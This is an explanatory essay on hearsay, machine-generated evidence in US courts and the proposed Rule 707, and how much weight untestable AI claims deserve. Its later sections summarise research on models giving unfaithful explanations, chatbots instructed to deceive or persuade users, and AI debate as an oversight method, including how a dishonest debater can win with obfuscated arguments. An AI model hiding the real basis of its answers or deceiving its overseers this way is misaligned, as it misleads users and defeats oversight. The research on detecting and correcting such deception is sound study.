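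English trials must also satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives a defendant the right to examine witnesses against him. The European Court of Human Rights used to treat a conviction as unfair if it rested solely or decisively on an untested statement. English judges resisted, and in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. United Kingdom* (2011) the court softened its position. It now considers whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, how important the statement was, and whether other safeguards made up for the defendant being unable to question her.

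Al-Khawaja was a doctor convicted of indecently assaulting two patients. One had died before the trial, and the jury heard her statement to the police. The court found no violation, partly because two of her friends testified that she had told them about the assault soon afterward, and the other patient described a very similar assault in person. Tahery's conviction for a stabbing rested on a statement by the only person who claimed to have seen him do it, and that witness was too afraid to testify. Tahery could deny the accusation but had no effective way to test it, so the court found his trial unfair.

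In *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015), two women who had accused a man of robbing them returned to Latvia and refused to testify at his trial. The court held that the lack of a good reason for a witness's absence weighs heavily but does not automatically make a trial unfair. It also required safeguards whenever an untested statement carried significant weight, even if it was not clearly decisive. The court accepted that there was a good reason for the women's absence, but Germany lost because the authorities could have appointed a lawyer to attend for the suspect when a judge questioned the women before the trial, but did not.

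This approach is closer to *Roberts* than to *Crawford*, since supporting evidence can make up for the defendant never having questioned his accuser. It also shows why being "decisive" is a poor measure of how dangerous a statement is. On the earlier figures, the manager's report would raise a juror's certainty of guilt from 66% to 90%, the assumed threshold for conviction. The report would be decisive, but the juror would be right to rely on it.

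### What is known about real verdicts

Nobody appears to have measured whether changing the hearsay rule makes real verdicts more or less accurate. Neither the work on child abuse trials in Sacramento and Phoenix nor the survey of jurors who had decided real abuse cases compared verdicts under different rules. Sevier's 2016 statement that researchers had not yet conducted field studies of hearsay overlooks both.

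England's reform is a poor natural experiment because the 2003 Act also made it easier to tell juries about a defendant's past misconduct, and that change took effect only a few months before the hearsay provisions. Either change could have caused a rise in convictions, and a rise would not show whether the additional people convicted were guilty.

The effect of *Crawford* is just as hard to see in verdicts. In a survey published in 2005 by the law professor Tom Lininger, most of the West Coast prosecutors' offices that replied said the decision had significantly impeded domestic violence prosecutions, and that they had become more likely to drop charges when a victim would not cooperate. Prosecutors have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, much of the effect is on cases that never reach a jury, and a comparison of verdicts would not show it.

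## How courts treat statements made by machines

The hearsay rule and the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause deal with what people say, so US courts usually hold that neither applies to an accusation produced by a computer program. A jury may therefore hear the accusation even if nobody in the courtroom can explain how the program arrived at it.

### Why machine output is not hearsay

*United States v. Hamilton* (2005) shows how courts apply the principle that only a person's assertion can be hearsay. Prosecutors wanted to link a man to child pornography posted to an internet newsgroup. They relied partly on the header attached to each image, which included the poster's screen name and IP address. The appeals court held that the header was not hearsay because the computer hosting the newsgroup had generated it automatically. No person had asserted anything, so there was neither a statement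 nor a declarant.

Computer output can be hearsay only if a person made the assertion it contains. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally reentering the country said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. The prosecution showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack north of the border, at the coordinates an agent said she had recorded during the arrest. The appeals court reasoned that a tack placed and labeled by hand would have been hearsay, but it found that the program had placed this one automatically, so the rule did not apply.

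Emails and typed bank entries remain hearsay even when they are stored on a computer. The same reasoning applies to human words that an AI system passes along. If a program summarizes a recorded interview in which a shop worker accused a man of theft, her accusation still needs a hearsay exception to be admitted. The hearsay rule does not cover whether the program summarized her correctly.

### The absent analyst and the program

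In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a laboratory analyst had certified the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood but did not testify. The state instead called a colleague who had not watched the test, and the US Supreme Court held that this violated the driver's right to confront the analyst. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the Court was not deciding whether a state could offer only a machine's printout.

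In *United States v. Washington* (2007), technicians ran a driver's blood through laboratory instruments, which printed data indicating alcohol and the drug PCP. The laboratory's director interpreted the data for the jury, and the technicians never testified. An appeals court allowed this because the technicians knew nothing about what was in the blood except what the machines had printed. A dissenting judge thought the data were the technicians' statements.

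That driver could at least question the director, who was an expert. Suppose a camera in the shop filmed the thief. A police examiner compares the film with a photograph of the defendant, writes "same man" in a report and then moves abroad. Unless she testifies, the prosecution probably can't use the report. Now suppose a facial recognition program makes the same comparison and prints "match". A clerk testifies that he loaded the images and pressed a button. If the judge admits the result, the defense can ask what he loaded, but the clerk can't explain why the program found a match or how often it is wrong.

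The difference between how courts treat machine output and analysts' reports may be growing. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, lower courts disagree about whether *Smith v. Arizona* stops an expert from even relying on an absent analyst's testimonial report, and most seem to think it does. As an absent analyst's work becomes harder to use, prosecutors gain more by letting a program draw the conclusion.

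### Roth's case for testing machines as sources

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine's credibility can matter even though its output is not hearsay. When a facial recognition program reports a "match" on a shop's film, jurors who accept the result are trusting the program to be right, much as they would trust a witness. Some courts and scholars had treated the human designer or operator as the real declarant. Roth answered that these people are only partly responsible for what a machine reports. The programmer who wrote the software, for example, has never seen the film and has no opinion about who is in it.

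She accepted that machines do not have dishonest characters or lose their memories. But she found that they have counterparts to the other weaknesses of human witnesses, and she called these "black box" dangers. The table applies her categories to the shop case.

| Weakness in a person | Counterpart in a machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Falsehood by design, whether a person wrote the code or the machine learned it | The vendor sets the program to print "match" on thin evidence because customers want results |
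| Ambiguity | Imprecise or misleading output | The program prints "97", a similarity score, and jurors read it as a 97% chance of guilt |
| Faulty perception | Errors of analysis, from bad design, bad input or worn equipment | The program learned from daylight photographs, and the film is dark |
| Faulty memory | None | |

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of machines designed to produce false test results. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

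Questioning a person in court would expose few of these faults, so Roth proposed other safeguards. Before trial, the opposing party would get access to the system, which might include its source code. It would also get the machine's earlier outputs, just as federal prosecutors must hand over a witness's earlier statements about the subject of his testimony. Someone would test the system before a jury relied on it. Roth also discussed jury instructions, live testimony by designers and requiring supporting evidence for some kinds of output.

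Testing is the most valuable of these because a program can repeat its task thousands of times on images where the right answer is known. Suppose that in good light the program prints "match" for 95% of pairs of images that show the same person and 1% of pairs that show different people. Its likelihood ratio is 95, so a match should raise a juror's estimate of guilt from 20% to 96%. Suppose the figures are 80% and 20% in light as poor as the shop's. The ratio is then only 4, and a match should raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. A juror who knew only the results for good light would overestimate the probability of guilt by 46 percentage points.

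These figures assume that other evidence had already pointed to the man. If the police found him by comparing the film with 100,000 photographs, even a 1% error rate would also have produced about 1,000 matches with innocent people.

If the vendor allows such tests, they supply the benchmark that research on hearsay lacks. They give only an average, so they can't show whether this particular match is a mistake. But the defense could look for signs of a mistake by rerunning the software with the film brightened or with a photograph of the man's brother, and it has no similar way to check the statement of an absent human declarant.

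### What proposed Rule 707 would require

Federal rulemakers have taken up part of this agenda. Rule 702 already requires judges to screen expert testimony for reliability, a task the Supreme Court gave them in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), so an expert who relies on an AI system has to justify doing so. But the rule does not clearly apply if the output is offered with only a written certificate, or through a witness who, in the rulemaking committee's phrase, merely "pressed the button". The party offering it may then need only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find it authentic.

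The proposed rule would close this gap. As National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) quotes the published version, it covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers "without an expert witness" but that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements that Rule 702 sets for experts. In the shop case, the prosecution would have to show that each of these was more likely than not:

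- The match would help the jury decide who took the watch.
- The program had enough to work with, such as a clear enough view of the thief's face.
- Its method of comparing faces is reliable.
- It applied that method reliably to this film.

A thermometer reading would not have to pass this test, because the published rule exempted "simple scientific instruments".

### The objections

The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting of federal court rules, approved the proposal for publication in June 2025. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Above the Law, a legal news site, reported that lawyers on both sides questioned the proposal at the January 15 hearing.

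According to LexVisio (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony can already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Those rules can do so when an expert testifies, but Rule 702 refers to a witness, so a judge would have to interpret it broadly to cover a printout.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers any computer printout. Under that reading, lawyers could demand a reliability hearing for evidence that nobody seriously doubts.

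NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defense lawyers, raised a more serious objection. It said the rule "explicitly envisions" machine evidence without an expert, when the lack of an expert was the problem. A prosecutor might read the rule as permission not to call an expert. NACDL added that states tend to copy the federal rules, so a mistake would spread and be hard to correct.

Others wanted the rule to set its own standards. Written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The drawback is that the same output would face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

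People also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. A few thought the committee should wait to see how AI develops. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The best argument for the rule is that exclusion makes parties produce better evidence, which Nance argued in defense of excluding some hearsay. The argument is stronger for machine output than for hearsay, because a vendor can nearly always run a validation study and has little reason to pay for one if courts admit its output anyway. It holds even if jurors weigh machine output sensibly, because they can't allow for an error rate that nobody has measured. If jurors trust machines too much, the case for screening is even stronger.

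The rule would also apply to defendants. A defendant who wanted to use a program's output to show that someone else was the thief would have to prove that the program was reliable, and he may not be able to afford an expert to do so. Neither version of the rule demands less of the defense than of the prosecution, but there is a reason to do so if convicting the innocent is much worse than acquitting the guilty.

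### The May 2026 revision

On May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee considered a new draft that addressed several of these objections. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also addresses NACDL's main complaint: the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced it reliably. The judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only "in exceptional circumstances."

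The new definition of artificial intelligence, which comes from a 2020 statute, is so broad that it could cover a thermostat. It includes machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A separate clause exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof, which should prevent the most frivolous disputes.

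The explanatory note to the draft resembles Roth's proposals in several ways, and she attended the May meeting by invitation. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it. They would also ask what records the system keeps and what it deletes. A deleted record can leave nobody able to check or repeat a result, even though Roth may be right that machines do not forget.

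According to the note, when nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, judges should exclude the output in most cases, but the party offering it should be able to overcome the problem by showing how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. This seems sensible, because researchers can measure error rates without understanding how the program works.

Even under this draft, the expert might appear only before the judge, and the party could then present the output to the jury without an expert. The note concedes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern." It suggests that the opponent attack the output with contrary data, expert testimony or the system's own inconsistent results, and that the judge instruct jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. That instruction is easier to follow than an order to ignore what they have heard,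 but it doesn't tell them how often this machine is wrong.

The Advisory Committee agreed that a rule this different would need another round of public comment, and it decided not to ask for one yet. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, had suggested that technology experts examine the draft first. The Advisory Committee made the decision in May and reported it to the Standing Committee for information, though the law firm Proskauer says the Standing Committee sent the rule back at its meeting on June 3 and 4.

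### The October 2026 meeting

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Advisory Committee's October 15 meeting in Boston, which began with a panel on deepfakes (convincing recordings or images fabricated with AI). Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

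Deepfakes raise a different problem from the one Rule 707 addresses. Everyone agrees that a machine produced the facial recognition result, and the dispute is over whether it is right. If there were a recording of the shop worker accusing the man, the parties might dispute whether she ever spoke. The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for such disputes. A party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

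The committee has held this draft back because few courts have faced the problem. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had seen a recording or photograph challenged as a deepfake. Brinsa notes that such a survey misses fakes that nobody challenged. One surveyed judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, which prosecutors later dropped. It is not known whether the informant used AI.

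The meeting's outcome for Rule 707 is less clear than what the deepfake panel said. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says that worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI have bogged down the judiciary's whole effort to write AI rules, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, how individual judges read rules written for human witnesses will largely determine whether anyone has to show that a program is reliable before a jury hears its conclusion.

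## Whether AI claims that cannot be tested deserve a discount

Proposed Rule 707 would have judges screen AI systems' answers in some federal trials, but most people who rely on such answers do so outside court, without that screening. They might ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, for example, and often they can't check the reply. The weight the reply deserves depends on how often such systems are right and on whether anything pushes this one toward a false answer. Researchers have separately studied how much weight people actually give such replies, using experiments much like those on mock jurors.

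### An AI system compared with an absent declarant

The shop worker can't answer questions because she never comes to court. A user can ask an AI system any number of questions, and can also clear the conversation and start again, which a lawyer can't do with a witness. Being able to question an AI system may help less than it seems to, because asking a witness how she knows something helps only if her answer reflects how she came to believe it. If the worker admits that a display case was in the way, she is describing the real source of her belief. An AI system's explanation may have little to do with what produced its answer.

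Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint toward one option, such as a remark that the user favors it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In Young's own tests of 12 models that anyone can download, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a rough keyword count, the models' working notes mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and their final answers only 28.6%, so a user who reads only the answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned.

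An AI system can give an unfaithful explanation and still answer correctly. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link between unfaithful explanations and wrong answers. A user who catches a system giving a false explanation has reason not to rely on its explanations, but may have learned little about whether its answer is right. A lawyer who caught the worker inventing a reason would have much better grounds for doubting her.

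Asking an AI system about itself is especially unpromising. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that chatbots usually deny being conscious, may affirm it if a user tells them to ignore their guidelines, and often describe a human life when asked to write a diary. She argues that such reports are evidence only if they refer to something in the system that causes them. The same doubt applies to more ordinary remarks like "I checked the records twice."

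Repeating the question also has limits, because a second run of the same AI system adds much less evidence than a second worker who had seen the theft from another aisle would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models' estimates of unknown quantities. Repeated runs of one model varied independently around the same error, so averaging them removes the variation but not the error. Switching to a different model doesn't solve the problem, because the models tended to err on the same items in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, which is at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)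 calculates that a unanimous verdict from ten AI judges carried about as much evidence as one from 3.5 independent judges.

### What a possible motive does to a claim

An AI system can also give a false answer because someone instructed it to, or because its training rewarded answers of that kind. For the arithmetic, a motive is anything that pushes the system toward one answer regardless of whether that answer is true, so the system doesn't have to want anything.

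Suppose an AI system reviews the shop's film and reports that the man took the watch. The shop has since erased the film, so nobody can check the report. In tests on film of known events, the system reported a theft in 95% of real thefts and in 5% of innocent visits. Its report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 and should raise an estimate of guilt from 20% to 83%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shop's owner, hoping for an insurance payment, instructed the system to blame the man whatever the film showed. If the man is guilty, the chance of an accusation is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. If he is innocent, it is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145. The ratio falls from 19 to 6.6. The last column of the table is for a system that makes mistakes only when instructed to.

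| Chance that the owner gave the instruction | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt | Probability of guilt if the system made no mistakes of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 83% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 62% | 71% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 42% | 45% |

Better technology helps little when a motive is possible. If there is a 10% chance that the owner gave the instruction, eliminating every ordinary mistake raises the estimate only from 62% to 71%. Tests run before the owner gave the instruction don't help either.

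Asking more copies would not solve the problem, because they would all have the same instruction. If three copies accused the man and their ordinary errors were independent, the ratio with no possible motive would be 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859. With a 10% chance of the shared instruction, it would be 8.7, and no number of copies could raise it above 10. If the owner might instead have instructed the system to protect the man, an accusation would keep its full ratio of 19, as it did when the manager was the man's friend.

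The right discount depends on facts about the particular claim, such as the system's error rate on similar material and who could have instructed the system. We can't determine either just from knowing that a machine produced the claim.

### How much people believe AI systems

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether users can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers to difficult questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer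 75% to 78% of the time. So the models contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. But people did trust answers that began "I am not sure" less than those that began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

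On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This is weaker evidence of a general tendency, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5, for instance, got only 55% of its set right. Someone who correctly judged a model's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The models are also several generations old.

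More recent systems have not made errors easier to notice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed a political issue with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Conversations with AI averaged about 37 factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

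The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. This is evidence that listeners were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But the change in their opinions is not evidence that they overvalued the claims, since nobody can say how far a good argument about government policy should move someone. Among people whom the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the change had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

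Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students puzzles about physics, probability and logic that had correct answers. After answering, the students discussed five of the puzzles with an AI adviser that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the adviser always defended the right answer for some students and always defended the wrong one for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched answers.

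| Experiment | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, learned the answer after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct, learned the answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not hold four wrong answers in a row against the adviser. The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance. With feedback, students learned quickly, but they did not work out why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought the consistently wrong adviser was about equally likely to be making mistakes or to have been instructed to mislead them. In the shop example, those possibilities need very different treatment, because asking more copies can expose ordinary mistakes but not an instruction that all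 of them share.

In the last experiment, adults recruited online ended up with an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. Nearly everyone who had talked to the AI realized it was an AI. They evidently did not discount its advice compared with a person's, although that may be reasonable for physics puzzles, since a stranger on the internet probably knows less about them than the AI does.

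An AI answer also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They picked questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In one experiment, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In another, it lowered accuracy from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one made them consult the AI somewhat less and answer a little more accurately.

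Participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail, so following its advice was not foolish. Jones and colleagues likewise told their advisers to defend false answers far more often than an ordinary chatbot would give them. These experiments therefore show that people usually fail to notice when an AI claim is false, but not that they overvalue AI claims on average in everyday use.

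People can also like an AI system's advice without being persuaded by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before making it. They rated the chatbots as more rational and trustworthy, but those who spoke to a chatbot made much the same donations as those who received human advice or none. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that AI raised donations to a charity well above what professional fundraisers achieved. Their system was instructed to get people to donate, which may explain the difference.

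### The cues that are missing

Mock jurors discount hearsay partly because they can see its flaws. The witness says "she told me", and the person who saw the event is absent, sometimes for a suspicious reason. A chatbot's answer shows neither flaw, because it comes directly from the system the user asked and no better witness is obviously missing.

Much of what a chatbot's answer contains is nevertheless secondhand. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony without becoming a speaker who takes responsibility for what it asserts. The paper also predicts that training preserves general patterns in human writing better than it preserves who said what. An answer about a medicine may derive from a clinical trial, or from a forum post about a news story about the trial, and the user sees one confident paragraph either way.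 In court, the forum post would be multiple hearsay, and Sevier's mock jurors would have discounted it at every step.

People usually lose detail when they retell something, and vague accounts make listeners cautious. AI systems give long, specific answers whether or not the answers are right, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises people's confidence in an answer. Interviewers' tidy summaries of children's statements could have a similar effect on mock jurors.

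Some displays of AI advice add a misleading cue. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with written specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people who could see this followed the advice more. The researchers had arranged for the system to be right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the two conclusions conflict did not change what people did.

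Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 British adults in the week before the requirement took effect. A chatbot that argued for a policy moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The label added almost no information, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

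A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and conceal the attempt. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. Sevier's mock jurors behaved similarly when they learned that a prosecutor was shielding a caller from questions. People seem able to discount an AI claim for a suspicious motive if someone tells them about it. A campaign that wants to mislead them has no reason to disclose its motive, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

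No experiment described here compares AI claims with hearsay. Researchers could run one by giving mock jurors the same account of a theft from a worker, her manager, or an AI system that had interviewed her. If mock jurors discount an account because it is evidently a retelling, they should discount the AI version much more when it opens with "the worker said" than when it only describes the theft.

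### Questioning a system that may mislead

Users can question an AI system themselves, which is the obvious substitute for a lawyer's cross-examination. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a game in which players questioned two chatbots about an incident such as a stolen password, knowing that one had permission to deceive. They could ask each chatbot up to four questions. In 415 completed games, players identified the deceptive chatbot 56.6% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

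The deceptive chatbot tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. A simple rule based on those features identified it 75.6% of the time, so the players had better evidence than they used. But brevity isn't a good general sign of deceit, because the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made many inaccurate claims in very long messages, and a developer who knew about the rule could train a chatbot to avoid those features.

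Questions work better when they test the explanation instead of asking for another one. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and ask again. If the system attributes its match to the thief's coat, someone could change the coat's color in the film. An unchanged answer would show that the coat was not decisive. No lawyer could do this with the worker, who saw the event once. However, the method tests only whether an explanation is faithful, not whether the answer is true.

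When one person questions one model, the questioning can fail to expose a false answer that the model is defending. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment of this kind, many of the human judges' errors arose because the model's arguments had obscured the evidence they needed. A good cross-examiner usually knows the case well enough to notice what is missing, but most chatbot users ask questions because they don't know the subject that well.

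### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that a second AI system could supply the missing expertise. Two systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides which answer is right. As in a trial, the judge doesn't have to find the flaws in an argument, because the opponent has a reason to point them out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people on topics that few of them knew much about, such as "mirror life". Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single copy argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

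The improvement is encouraging but not large. Guessing would have produced 50%, and the group that read debates started with unusually low accuracy. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the gap between the two final scores would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined judges' votes and weighted them by confidence. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate added no improvement. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and apparently reduced Claude Sonnet 4's.

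Critics can also object to the comparison because an ordinary chatbot is not told to defend a randomly chosen answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses the term "open consultancy" for the ordinary arrangement, in which the model may argue for whichever answer it favors. Its authors knew of no published test with human judges in which any other method of overseeing a modern model did better. Debate may therefore be worth the trouble mainly when someone suspects that the system is misleading them.

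A more basic objection is that a dishonest debater can win by making a complicated argument. Suppose one system defends the man with a hundred-step argument about camera angles and clock settings, and one step is wrong. If its opponent cannot find that step, the argument looks to the judge the same as a sound one that nobody can refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces this "obfuscated arguments problem" to work by Beth Barnes in 2020 and describes a partial answer that Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025. In their version of debate, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it does not need to find the exact flaw. The mathematical guarantee covers only problems that break down into parts in a sufficiently stable way, and nobody has shown that disputes about what happened in a shop do so.

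Two further worries remain even if the honest side wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can establish the right claim but still mislead the judge by how it frames true evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four declined as the system being overseen grew stronger.

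### Checks that need no trust in the speaker

Some claims come with evidence that anyone can check. The clearest example is a computer-checked proof. A program called a proof assistant accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or from an AI system instructed to deceive. On Tribe's triangle, the reader goes straight along the base from the statement to the fact.

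Readers must still trust that the proof assistant works and that the formal statement means what they think it means. A system could prove a theorem slightly different from the one somebody asked about. Of the four weaknesses of hearsay, ambiguity therefore remains, while insincerity, bad memory and bad perception no longer matter.

Young describes a method that translates a question into computer code and then runs the code to get the answer, which guarantees that the stated reasoning is the reasoning used. The method works for structured problems but fails for open-ended ones, which cannot be translated into code. Few everyday claims can be translated this way. For example, no program can derive from rules whether a man took a watch.

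But a system can often point to evidence that people can examine. If the shop had kept its film, the system could report that the man's hand goes into his coat at 3:42, and the jury could watch that moment. The system's honesty would then hardly matter, except that it might have left out a later moment when he put the watch back. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that being able to verify a claim predicts people's reliance on AI better than receiving an explanation does.

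### The cost of discounting everything

If people can't tell when an AI system is wrong, they might do better to trust all its claims a little less. This would correct a general tendency to overestimate AI systems, if there is one. But it wouldn't help people tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and it would lead them to make less use of the accurate ones.

In the used-car experiment, people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so overriding the same number of cases at random would have rejected correct advice in 22.9% and incorrect advice in 7.6%. People were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject, so more skepticism would mostly have led them to reject more good advice.

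Telling people about a chatbot's motive has a similar drawback. The disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested halved the chatbot's influence, although 95.7% of its claims scored as accurate. People had good reason to be wary of a system with a hidden purpose, since accurate claims can still be one-sided, but they had no way to separate the sound claims from the rest.

In the example of the erased film, someone who ignores the system's report stays at 20%, and someone who takes it at face value goes to 83%. If there is no chance that the owner gave the instruction, ignoring the report is an error of 63 points. If the chance is 10%, the correct figure is 62%, so ignoring the report is still twice as large an error as believing it outright. Ignoring it is the smaller error only when the chance exceeds about 19%. The chance might well be that high for a shop owner with an insurance claim,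 but not for the maker of a pocket calculator.

People can tell right claims from wrong ones to some extent. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students' first conversation was about a question they felt sure about. When the adviser disagreed, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Knowing something about the subject evidently helps. So does finding out afterward whether the advice was correct, which led students to start distrusting a bad adviser within five conversations. But people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't already know, and they may not find out for decades whether some advice was correct, such as whether a diet will protect their heart.
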